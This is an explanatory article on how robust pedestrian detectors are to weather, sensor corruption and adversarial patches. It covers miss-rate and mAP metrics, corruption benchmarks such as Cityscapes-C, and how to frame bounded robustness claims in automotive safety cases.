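# How robust are pedestrian detectors? Evidence from weather, sensor faults and adversarial patches, and the safety claims it supports

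## What it means to claim that a pedestrian detector is robust

A pedestrian detector is a trained model that takes a camera image (or other sensor data) and returns boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score. Driver-assistance and self-driving systems rely on these models to decide when to brake. Researchers mostly rank detectors on images from ordinary driving. Robustness concerns how a detector's performance changes when the images get worse or when somebody tries to make it fail.

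An adversarial patch is a pattern, on card or clothing, computed so that a detector misses the person who carries it. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers tested one on a person standing still, filmed from a car over the last 20 metres of its approach. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but failed completely when they held an A4 print of the patch. This was a small test with only one person, but it shows the effect.

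Fog, unlike an adversarial patch, is a corruption, meaning a change to the sensor data that nobody designed to fool the model. Rain, noise, blur and a scratched lens are other examples. Detectors' performance tends to decline gradually as corruption gets stronger. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applied a mix of artificial corruptions to a standard set of photographs at increasing strength, and the scores of all four recent detectors it tested fell steadily.

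People call a detector "robust" if it resists fog, and also if it resists adversarial patches. These claims have different logical forms, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. To see why, it helps to know what a detector outputs and how researchers count its mistakes.

### From image to boxes

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built a fairly simple detector, described in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, that serves as an example. A neural network turns the image into a grid of numerical features. Three small output layers then estimate, for each place in the grid, whether the centre of a pedestrian lies there, how tall the pedestrian is, and how far to adjust the position. This produces many candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. Unless someone has checked these scores against outcomes, we can't treat them as probabilities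 and assume that 90% of boxes scored 0.9 contain a pedestrian.

Many of the candidate boxes are near-copies around the same person. Non-maximum suppression removes them by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating the procedure with the best box remaining. In crowds, this can delete the box around a second person standing behind the first. The detector then discards any remaining box that scores below a confidence threshold.

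Engineers choose that threshold. A lower one finds more people but also produces more boxes around nothing, so a miss rate means very little unless the threshold is stated. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and examined each at the threshold where it missed the fewest people close to the car. At those thresholds, the detector with the fewest "ghost" boxes, meaning boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, still produced 0.48 per image, or about one every two images. These figures come from single images, before any later stage of the system has filtered the boxes.

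### Counting misses

Somebody first has to draw the correct boxes by hand. A detection then counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn box well enough, and the usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

IoU = (area the two boxes share) / (area the two boxes cover together)

Suppose the hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detection counts as correct. If the box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would drop to 0.33, and the scoring program would record a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although a braking system might have reacted well to that box.

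TU Delft, which runs the EuroCity Persons benchmark for pedestrian detection, publishes the matching rule in full. Each real pedestrian can match only one detection. If several fit, the one with the highest score wins and the rest are false positives. Pedestrians left without a match are misses. At a given confidence threshold,

miss rate = misses / (pedestrians found + misses)

false positives per image = false positives / number of images

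This invented example has ten images containing five pedestrians. The table lists the detector's six boxes in order of score, and each row gives the totals when the threshold is just low enough to include that box.

| Score | What the box covers | Pedestrians found | Miss rate | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian 1 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian 2 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0 |
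| 0.80 | a road sign | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0.1 |
| 0.60 | pedestrian 3 | 3 of 5 | 40% | 0.1 |
| 0.40 | pedestrian 3 again | 3 of 5 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | pedestrian 4 | 4 of 5 | 20% | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5 this detector misses 40% of pedestrians and raises one false alarm per ten images. To compare detectors without arguing about thresholds, researchers boil the whole table down to one number. The log-average miss rate takes nine false-positive rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, reads off the lowest miss rate the detector reaches without exceeding each one, and forms the geometric mean. In the example the nine readings are 60% four times, 40% twice and 20% three times:

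log-average miss rate = exp[(4 ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.4 + 3 ln 0.2) / 9] ≈ 0.38

The same table can also be summarised by average precision. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, recall is the share of pedestrians found, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. The detector finds four of the five pedestrians, at precisions of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, and each adds a fifth to recall. The missed pedestrian adds nothing, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5, or about 0.68, where higher is better. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over object classes, and often over several overlap thresholds too.

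According to *SecMLOps* (2026), the log-average miss rate is the most popular measure for pedestrian detection, while *EPSM* (2025) gives average precision and mAP as the usual ones for object detection in general. This difference complicates safety arguments because no formula converts a fall in mAP under fog into a number of missed pedestrians. None of these measures describes the detector as it would run in a car, and the 38% above, for example, is not the miss rate at any threshold in the table.

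A detector's average score also depends on which pedestrians are counted. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h on a road with poor grip needs about 22 metres to brake for a pedestrian. They used that distance to separate foreground from background in CityPersons, a well-known set of German street images. Of the clearly visible pedestrians, 348 were in the foreground and 1,269 in the background, so the usual score mostly reflects people the car has time to avoid. Of the four model types they trained, the one that came second on the usual score came last for people in the foreground when only ghost boxes were counted as false alarms.

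Other studies also show how many failures an overall average can hide. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) reports a log-average miss rate of 29% for all pedestrians over 50 pixels tall, but 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) tested a detector on frames selected for their risk (hidden pedestrians, small ones, crowds) and found that it missed 87.3% of the people in them. Those frames were meant to be hard, so the figure does not estimate performance on the road.

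### Accident and attack

So far the averages have concealed hard cases that nobody arranged. Attack adds a person who goes looking for them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the distinction into two formulas. They wrote them for classifiers, models that give a whole image one label. Let f be the model, x an image, y its correct label and P a probability over images. Corruption robustness is

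E over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

where E stands for the average over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is often

min over disturbances δ smaller than b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

where b is a small budget for how much the attacker may change. For a detector, read "the person is found" in place of "the label is correct". Nearly all of the difference lies in the first symbol, an average in one formula and a minimum in the other. (Read literally, the second formula applies a single disturbance to every image. That happens to suit a printed patch, which cannot change from frame to frame. Many digital attacks compute a fresh disturbance for each image, which is harder to withstand.)

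For corruption, a robustness claim concerns miss rates across conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in dense fog, and that 1% of pedestrian encounters happen in dense fog and the rest happen in clear air. The overall miss rate is 2.18%, which looks low but doesn't reflect the much higher risk to pedestrians in fog. A careful claim therefore gives the rate for each condition as well as the overall rate. More testing in the relevant conditions makes both estimates more accurate.

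Attacks have no natural frequency to estimate, so a robustness claim instead needs a threat model, which sets limits on the attacker's knowledge of the detector, the size and position of the pattern, and the camera's viewpoint. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a typical threat model, in which the attacker wears the patch to avoid detection by a surveillance system. They have complete knowledge of the detector while they design the pattern, and the camera may view them at varying distances and angles. A claim of robustness under this threat model covers every pattern the attacker could produce within those limits, including patterns nobody has thought of yet.

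A detector's average success rate over all possible patch patterns can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how it performs against an attacker. Imagine a patch made of a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares. There are 2^100 such patterns, about 10^30. Suppose a billion of them hide the wearer. A tester who tries a million patterns at random will almost certainly find none of these and report a success rate of 100%. An attacker who knows the detector can instead adjust a pattern step by step, keeping each change that lowers the detector's confidence that a person is present, and needs to find only one of the billion.

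Testing with real attacks is much better than running random trials, but while one patch that works refutes the claim that no patch works, a hundred failures don't prove it. The usual measure, attack success rate, is itself an average. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers wore a 24 cm square print, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. A low success rate in an experiment like that would be evidence that the print is ineffective, but only weak evidence that the detector is robust. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes a related point about defences. A figure such as 90% accuracy under attack doesn't show how little it takes to break the easiest cases, which are the ones an attacker will choose if they can.

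The largest comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), found no correlation between 61 object detectors' resistance to corruption, such as fog, and their resistance to attack. Detectors with better scores on clean images tended to do better under corruption, and this link was strong. The link between clean scores and resistance to attack was weak at best, and the researchers' own summary is that there was none. The lack of correlation between the two kinds of resistance calls for some caution, because the researchers scored each detector by the corruption it handled worst. Nearly all of them collapsed under a few kinds of simulated fog and motion blur, which left little variation to correlate. The attacks were also faint changes spread over the whole image, not printed patches. Still, an argument from fog results to patches would need evidence of a link, and this study found none.

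### The form of a bounded claim

"The detector is robust" is thus too vague to test. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, arrive at something testable in three steps. The ideal claim would be that for every possible input the model gives the specified output. Nobody can write that specification for "looks like a pedestrian", which is why engineers use machine learning for the job in the first place. So the second version restricts the inputs to those that meet stated assumptions A, and the outputs to a stated safety guarantee G: whenever A holds, G holds. No detector achieves that without exception, so the third version adds a probability:

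P( G holds, given that the input meets A ) ≥ p

In words: for inputs that meet assumptions A, guarantee G holds with at least probability p. For corruption this works as it stands. A might be "daylight, light fog, pedestrian at least 100 pixels tall", G "a box with IoU above 0.5 at threshold 0.5", and p 95%. For attack the formula needs one addition, because a probability requires inputs that arrive by some sort of chance, and an attacker's pattern does not. The scenes can stay random while the pattern becomes a universal:

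P( G holds for every attack within the threat model, given that the scene meets A ) ≥ p

The patch claim is much harder to support because it must hold for every attack. For the corruption claim, a large enough random sample is sufficient. Feifel and colleagues trained eleven detectors of one type, and at a very low threshold all eleven found every one of the 348 foreground pedestrians. If those 348 were a random, independent sample, the result would support a true miss rate below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. The sample did not quite meet that condition, because the team had picked the final version of each model by its score on the same set of images, which biases the result in the model's favor. Adding more pedestrians, however many, would not make this evidence about patches.

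Even for accidental failures, Burton and colleagues require a separate argument that passing a test implies the probability claimed for the road. That argument must show that the test can expose the fault and that the sample represents the real inputs. They consider ordinary test sets poorly suited to uncovering robustness problems. Mathematical analysis of small disturbances can be exhaustive, but only around the particular images chosen for analysis, and they found no clear way to extend its results to all other images.

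The guarantee also has to match what the car needs, which is usually detection over several frames. Gauerhof and colleagues require that the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. Misses are likely to cluster in fog or when a pedestrian wears an adversarial patch, because both conditions persist from one frame to the next. Video therefore can't be assumed to make up for a weak detector. If misses were independent, a detector with a 40% miss rate per frame would miss a pedestrian five times in a row only about 1% of the time, but the rate is likely to be higher when misses cluster.

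### Where the claim sits in a safety argument

Many of the assumptions in A come from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated road, speed, light and weather conditions in which the system is designed to operate. In Gauerhof and colleagues' example, the car drives itself on UK roads in daylight and variable weather, and outside these conditions it hands over control or falls back to a safe mode. Within them, the detector must perform as required in every situation the car may meet. An ODD can exclude snow or night, but it is less obvious how it could exclude a pedestrian in a patterned shirt, who may appear on a UK road in daylight.

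A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. An automotive safety case must address, among other hazards, those covered by SOTIF (ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality"), which arise when a function works as built but not well enough. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim that can be true or false. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a goal follows from the smaller goals beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence such as a test report. The ODD usually belongs in a context box, which sets the scope or defines a term.

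An assumption, drawn as an oval marked A, is a statement the argument relies on without supporting it, and it applies to everything below the point where it is attached. An undeveloped goal, drawn as a rectangle with a hollow diamond underneath, is a claim the argument does not yet support. The choice between them matters in practice because entering "No pedestrian wears a pattern designed to defeat the detector" as an assumption removes attacks from the whole argument below it, whereas the corresponding undeveloped goal shows that attacks still have to be addressed.

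A minimal argument about one detector might have four boxes:

- Goal 1: The detector finds nearby pedestrians reliably enough within the ODD.
- Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: In light fog by day, the detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians taller than 100 pixels.
- Solution 1, supporting Goal 2: Report of the fog test.
- Goal 3, supporting Goal 1 and undeveloped: The detector finds pedestrians who wear any printed pattern up to 24 cm square.

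A fuller drawing would add a strategy between Goal 1 and the other two goals ("argument over accidental and deliberate causes of misses") and a context box that names the ODD. Goal 1 would also need a number, and Goal 3 a full threat model. As drawn, the argument does not establish Goal 1 because one of its two supports is missing, as the diamond shows. The Working Group stresses that GSN documents an argument but does not establish its truth. If an engineer deleted Goal 3, the diagram would still obey every rule of the notation, and a reviewer would have to notice that nobody had considered the shirt.

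## Controlled tests with synthetic fog, noise and blur

Fog tests can use photographs taken in real fog, but more often software adds the fog to photographs taken in good weather. Real fog is hard to schedule, and nobody can photograph the same street with and without fog while the same people stand in the same places.

The test has four steps:

1. Take driving images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes.
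2. Make altered copies of every image, one for each corruption at each severity level (the graded strength of the corruption, usually 1 to 5).
3. Run the same detector, without retraining or adjusting it, on the originals and on all the copies.
4. Score every set against the original boxes and compare the results with the clean score.

Fog does not move anyone, so the old boxes remain correct and nobody has to draw new ones.

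Many fog renderers use the Koschmieder model from atmospheric optics. For each pixel,

foggy value = clear value × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

Here d is the distance to the object in metres, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. β sets how dense the fog is, so raising it raises the severity. Foggy Cityscapes is a version of Cityscapes, the street images behind CityPersons, with fog added. Its densest setting is β = 0.02 per metre. At that density, a pedestrian keeps 64% of their contrast at Feifel and colleagues' braking distance of 22 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel, and motion blur averages neighbouring pixels along a line.

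### The first driving benchmark

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, brought this method to driving. They took the 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had made for classifiers and adapted them to images of any size. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
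- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

With five severity levels each, the 500 validation images of Cityscapes become 37,500 corrupted ones, which the team named Cityscapes-C. Two numbers summarise a detector's results. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the score P over all severities s and all corruptions c:

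mPC = (1/15) Σ over c of [ (1/5) Σ over s of P(c, s) ]

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the clean score:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

For Cityscapes, P is average precision, itself averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The team mainly tested Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. On Cityscapes, its score fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones, about a third of the clean score. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the same type of detector scored 36.3 on clean images and kept half of that under corruption. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

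How much a corruption changed the pixels poorly predicted how much it harmed detection. Detectors cope fairly well with fog and brightness changes, which alter nearly every pixel but leave local shapes intact. Impulse noise does far more harm, even though it changes only a few pixels.

The same experiments show why the benchmark includes all three numbers. On COCO, a larger image encoder raised Faster R-CNN's clean score from 36.3 to 41.3 and its mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lose about 18 points to corruption, but rPC rises from 50% to 57% because that loss is a smaller share of the higher clean score.

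rPC can also flatter a weak detector. To make detectors rely less on texture, the team repainted training images in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which keeps the shapes and replaces the surfaces. The results on Cityscapes were:

| Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Stylised only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Ordinary plus stylised | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

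The stylised-only detector has the best rPC, but the detector with mixed training performs better on both clean and corrupted images. Mixed training barely lowers performance on clean images and raises mPC by 41%. It also helped on Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog comes from a different renderer. In the densest fog, the ordinary detector's score fell to 18.7 and the mixed-training detector's to 26.2. Neither had seen fog in its Cityscapes training, so this is decent evidence that the gain is not limited to one set of image filters.

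### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*GIFT* (2026) reports recent Cityscapes-C results for each type of corruption. It counts a detection as correct at 50% overlap, which is more lenient than the 2019 measure, so the scores are not comparable. Two of the three detectors below use DINOv2, a large, general-purpose pre-trained image model. "Frozen DINOv2" leaves that model unchanged and trains only a Faster R-CNN detection head. GIFT also adjusts the model itself, using a small number of extra parameters.

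| Condition | Faster R-CNN | Frozen DINOv2 | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.2 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 14.5 | 23.2 |
| Impulse noise | 1.1 | 13.5 | 20.6 |
| Motion blur | 18.3 | 33.1 | 48.0 |
| Zoom blur | 2.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |
| Snow | 2.2 | 25.2 | 39.8 |
| Fog | 29.8 | 39.5 | 58.2 |
| JPEG compression | 15.1 | 31.8 | 48.1 |
| mPC, all 15 corruptions | 15.4 | 29.3 | 43.5 |
| rPC | 36% | 67% | 69% |

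The first two detectors score nearly the same on clean images, but one scores almost twice as high as the other under corruption. The comparison suggests that most of the robustness gain comes from the image encoder, since replacing it raises rPC from 36% to 67% and GIFT's fine-tuning adds two more points. Most of GIFT's advantage in mPC goes with a much higher clean score. The previous best method, from *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), reached an mPC of 35.6.

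Progress since 2019 has been large but uneven. GIFT loses only 7% of its clean score in the synthetic fog, but about two thirds under Gaussian noise, impulse noise and zoom blur.

Other detector families show similar weaknesses. On surveillance images, *OD-VIRAT* (2025) found that the scores of RetinaNet, a convolutional detector, and Deformable-DETR, a transformer, fell to roughly a third at the highest level of noise and of motion blur. A low mPC may also partly reflect a harsh choice of tests. The scores of the four detectors in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* fell more under corruptions designed as robustness tests than under distortions meant to mimic ordinary variation in picture quality.

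The method also works for LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, applied 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 scenes, producing over 1.1 million examples. The accuracy of eight detectors fell by 11% on average, and it still fell by more than 10% with extra training data or noise filtering. These results do not show that LiDAR is more robust than cameras, because several of the corruptions, such as rotating or stretching the objects, are not sensor faults, and nobody has matched their severities to those of the camera tests.

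### What the average hides

Suppose a detector has a clean score of 40, and a tester applies four corruptions.

| | Rain | Blur | Noise | Fog | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 75% |
| Detector B | 38 | 38 | 38 | 6 | 30 | 75% |

Detector A loses some accuracy under every corruption. Detector B is nearly unaffected by three corruptions but detects almost nothing in fog. The two have the same mPC and rPC, even though B is the better choice for a car that never drives in fog and is dangerous in one that does.

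Some detectors withstand one kind of image corruption but fail completely under another. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on drone images of the kind that rescuers use to find missing people. On SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in the heaviest synthetic rain, but at the heaviest low-light setting none of them found any of the 1,097 people. A single score for these detectors would hide that difference. The figures do not carry over to cars, because people look different from a drone than through a windscreen, but a single score for a car's pedestrian detector can hide the same kind of difference.

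AegisBench also set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it there, as an operator would have to, so its recall figures are easier to use in a safety argument than mPC. Fixed thresholds also expose false alarms. Under heavy synthetic sun glare, Faster R-CNN's false positives on SARD rose from 33 to 655. In a car, a similar increase could cause braking when nobody is in the way.

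Averaging over object classes can conceal pedestrians altogether. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real photographs of bad weather and darkness. For the person class, the score fell by these shares of its clear-weather value:

| Detector | Clear-weather score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
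|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.53 | 13% | 27% | 9% | 42% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.63 | 10% | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| YOLO11m | 0.64 | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.49 | 9% | 21% | 4% | 37% |
| DETR | 0.19 | 11% | 27% | 1% | 49% |

YOLO11m's loss in fog, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, was 0% because its average score rose slightly and the formula records any improvement as zero. Its score for people fell by a tenth, but a seven-point gain for buses offset this, even though the fog images contained only 23 buses. DETR's 1% loss in snow is also misleading, because its score for people was already so low in clear weather that it could not fall much further.

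The better detection of buses in fog probably comes from differences between the study's datasets, not from the fog itself. The clear scenes come from BDD100K, filmed in the United States, and the bad-weather scenes from ACDC, filmed in Switzerland. The drops therefore mix the effects of weather with those of different streets, vehicles and cameras, which cannot be separated using these figures. In a synthetic test, only the fog changes, so the tester knows it caused any loss.

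### What a severity level means

Controlled tests can also show how performance falls as a corruption becomes more severe, but only if the benchmark includes several severity levels. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* ran its common corruptions only at level 3. Even results from every level describe only average performance. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests models that count people in crowds, found that average error grew with severity for all 23 corruptions, but warns that this may not hold for every image or model. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in light fog but find the same one in thicker fog.

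The severity levels have no fixed physical meaning, because whoever builds the benchmark chooses them. *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark for systems that combine several car cameras into a view from above, uses severities chosen to avoid drastic losses in performance, on the grounds that such losses would make it hard to draw reliable conclusions. This is sensible for comparing models but awkward for a safety argument, because the drastic losses are the ones an engineer most needs to know about.

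Vinaykumar and Kamasani tied their levels to quantities that others can check. Their three low-light levels keep 33%, 13% and 4.5% of the light, and the darkest corresponds to a dim dusk exposure, not full night. Conditions with similar measurements could still differ in difficulty. Their heaviest smoke and dust reduce image contrast almost equally, yet one detector, YOLOv11, found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust.

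The same level can also have different effects on different cameras. The same rain removed at most 11% of detectors' recall on SARD but nearly all of it on HERIDAL, a second set of drone images. The difference comes from image size, not from the higher altitude of the HERIDAL drones. The software scales rain streaks and blur to the size of the frame, and HERIDAL frames are 4,000 pixels wide against 640 for SARD. At the top level, motion blur smears HERIDAL images over 100 pixels and SARD images over 16. Most people in both sets are between 32 and 96 pixels in size, so the blur is much larger relative to the person in HERIDAL. A car maker therefore needs to know the image size and the pedestrian's height in pixels to make much use of a result for "level 3 motion blur".

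*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) is a newer dataset for such tests. It contains ten short driving clips from Michigan, each with 60 corrupted versions (12 corruptions at five levels). Because the clips are continuous, with 128 frames each, they could show whether misses cluster from one frame to the next, which single images cannot. But DRIVE-C has no boxes around pedestrians and no detector scores. Its baseline model instead estimates a "sensor health" value for each clip, and those estimates correlate only weakly with the reference values (r = 0.34). For sensor noise, the model gave the noisiest clips higher health values than the mildest ones. The reference values do fall as severity rises, but Aher calculates them from the severity setting, so the fall is not evidence of harm to a detector.

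When images have no labelled boxes, a tester can use a detector's output on the clean versions as the reference. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues, 2022) did this for one unlabelled video collection. The score then measures agreement with that output, so any pedestrian the reference detector misses is not counted.

### Whether rendered weather resembles real weather

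A controlled test shows that the rendered fog caused the loss in performance, but not whether real fog would cause the same loss. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich generated the fog in Cityscapes-C with an algorithm that draws cloud-like textures without accounting for distance. In real fog, a distant pedestrian fades far more than a near one, as the Koschmieder formula shows. This difference may be one reason why detectors do so well in Cityscapes-C fog but much worse in the denser settings of Foggy Cityscapes, which do account for distance.

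*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) compares rain renderers with real rain. Its own renderer adds wet-road reflections, puddles and mist to the usual streaks, and in a survey of 77 people it ranked the most realistic of four. A detector built on DINOv2 scored 19.9 in the renderer's heaviest rain and 19.1 in real rain from the ACDC dataset.

The overall match at intensity 100 out of 100 results from errors in opposite directions that offset each other. The synthetic score matched the real one at intensity 40 for small objects and 60 for medium-sized objects, while large objects remained easier to detect in synthetic rain at every intensity. A second renderer, which the survey ranked last for realism, also came close to the real score at medium intensity. By a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ statistically, the heaviest synthetic rain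 was further from the real rain photographs (165) than the original dry photographs were (118). Matching the score for real rain is evidently easier than reproducing what real rain does to the image. The dry images also come from German streets and the rainy ones from Swiss streets, so rain may not explain all of the drop in score on the real rain photographs.

Real conditions also combine corruptions, but most benchmarks apply one at a time. Goyal and colleagues point out that in poor light, a short exposure gives a noisy image and a long one blurs anything that moves. When noise comes mainly from the random arrival of light, quadrupling the exposure time halves the relative noise but makes a walking pedestrian's blur four times as long. Night images usually have some of both. Separate scores for noise and blur don't show how well a detector handles both together, and adding the two losses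 would be a guess.

The test also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. mPC gives all 75 combinations of corruption and severity the same weight, so the heaviest impulse noise counts as much as the lightest fog, however common each is on the road. Vinaykumar and Kamasani state that they chose their levels to span mild to severe and did not fit them to real incidents. To turn such scores into an expected miss rate, an engineer would need separate weather and traffic records for the place where the car will drive.

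### Whether the detector had seen it before

Two detectors may score the same in synthetic fog only because one of them trained on that fog. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which concerns spotting small drones against the sky, a detector scored 0.229 in moderate synthetic fog when trained without fog and 0.829 when its training included foggy images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that such training also makes the score depend much less on how thick the fog is.

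Michaelis and colleagues intended their 15 corruptions to represent unexpected conditions, so they forbid training on any of them and supply four others for use during development. Training on fog is a good way to build a detector, but if a developer trains on the test corruptions, the test shows that the detector handles those filters and no longer provides evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

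It is less clear which conditions are new to the large pre-trained models at the top of the 2026 results. Faster R-CNN's Cityscapes training set is small, and anyone can inspect it for fog. A model such as DINOv2 has learned from so many images that some must show snow, fog and camera shake. Its advantage on Cityscapes-C is real but may come partly from having seen such images, and the benchmark cannot separate this from a general ability to handle new conditions.

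AegisBench directly tests how far such familiarity generalizes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on the two milder low-light levels but not the darkest. At that unseen level, recall rose from zero to between 6% and 19%, depending on the detector, so the total failure was at least partly due to a gap in the training data. They then tested YOLOv11, the detector that had gained most, on 300 real night photographs taken by drones. It found 2 of the 759 people in them before the extra training and 4 afterwards. The improvement on synthetic darkness barely carried over to these real images, though some of the failure is probably because they show lit city streets instead of rescue scenes.

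## Observations in real weather, with worn cameras and on test tracks

Testing on photographs of real fog removes any doubt about whether the fog is realistic. But the test sets are small, and their images usually differ from clear-weather photographs in ways other than the weather.

### How much a small set of real images can show

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes real bad-weather test sets as still relatively small. It reports that Foggy Driving has 101 photographs of real fog and that DAWN has 1,027 images spread over fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, or roughly 250 for each.

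For a safety claim, the number of pedestrians matters more than the number of images. If a detector misses 20 of the 100 pedestrians in a fog set, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 13% to 29%, assuming the pedestrians are a random, independent sample. Even a detector that found all 100 could have a true miss rate of up to 3%. The uncertainty is larger in real samples, because pedestrians photographed on the same foggy morning all share the same fog.

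Taylor and colleagues ran YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector, on DAWN without retraining it. They chose a single confidence threshold to keep misses within 20% over all four kinds of weather. At that threshold, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. This figure includes people, vehicles and all other objects, so it is not a miss rate for pedestrians. Mahin and colleagues scored people separately on ACDC's real photographs, and the scores of all five of their detectors fell far more at night than in fog.

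"Fog" is also a vague label. Synthetic fog has a known density, but photographers can't control the density of real fog. Unless someone measured the visibility when the images were taken, an engineer can't tell whether a good result covers the thick fog in the ODD or only haze.

### What a lower score in snow means

Mahin and colleagues' bad-weather photographs came from a different country than their clear ones, so the weather was not the only possible cause of the lower scores, a problem called confounding. Snowy photographs may also show people further away or closer together.

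For example, suppose a detector misses 10% of nearby pedestrians and 40% of distant ones, whatever the weather. In the clear-weather images 80% of the pedestrians are nearby, but in the snowy images only 40% are:

miss rate in clear weather = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

miss rate in snow = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%

Snow seems to add 12 points, although it has no effect on this detector. If the snowy images had more nearby pedestrians instead, the comparison could hide a real effect. Comparing pedestrians at similar distances corrects for this, but the method works only for recorded differences. Driving the same route with the same camera in both kinds of weather controls for streets and equipment, but not for who is out walking.

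In real driving, many conditions change at once. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector trained on one driving dataset, nuImages, missed 58% of the objects in another, BDD45K. Only 13% of the boxes it returned were wrong, so most of its errors were missed objects. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of this was due to the weather.

Confounding can invalidate a causal claim such as "Snow makes this detector miss more people." It is less of a problem for a claim about a rate, such as "In snow, within this ODD, the detector misses at most 28% of pedestrians." If people in the ODD stand further away or wear hoods when it snows, the rate should include the effect of those differences. But the images used to estimate the rate have to represent snowy driving in that ODD, and a public dataset from other roads and cameras probably doesn't.

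### Whether synthetic scores predict real ones

The ideal comparison would test one detector on the same streets in rendered and in real weather. Tijink and colleagues came fairly close to this with rain. Their two scores agreed, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

Another way to compare rendered fog with real fog is to train a detector on rendered fog and test it on real fog. If the two were closely alike, the training should make the detector much better in real fog. Taylor and colleagues list several results from such tests. Sakaridis and colleagues, who made Foggy Cityscapes, trained a detector further on synthetic fog, and its average precision for cars rose from 30.5 to 35.3 on 33 real fog images. For YOLOv3, an older detector, adding synthetic fog to the training raised the score on RTTS, a set of real hazy photographs, from 28.8 to 30.8.

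Gains on synthetic fog can be much larger. DA-Detect, a training method from 2023, raised its detector's score on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.4 to 42.3. These experiments used different detectors, methods and object classes, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable. But the results are consistent with Vinaykumar and Kamasani's findings on night photographs from drones, where extra training with synthetic darkness hardly helped.

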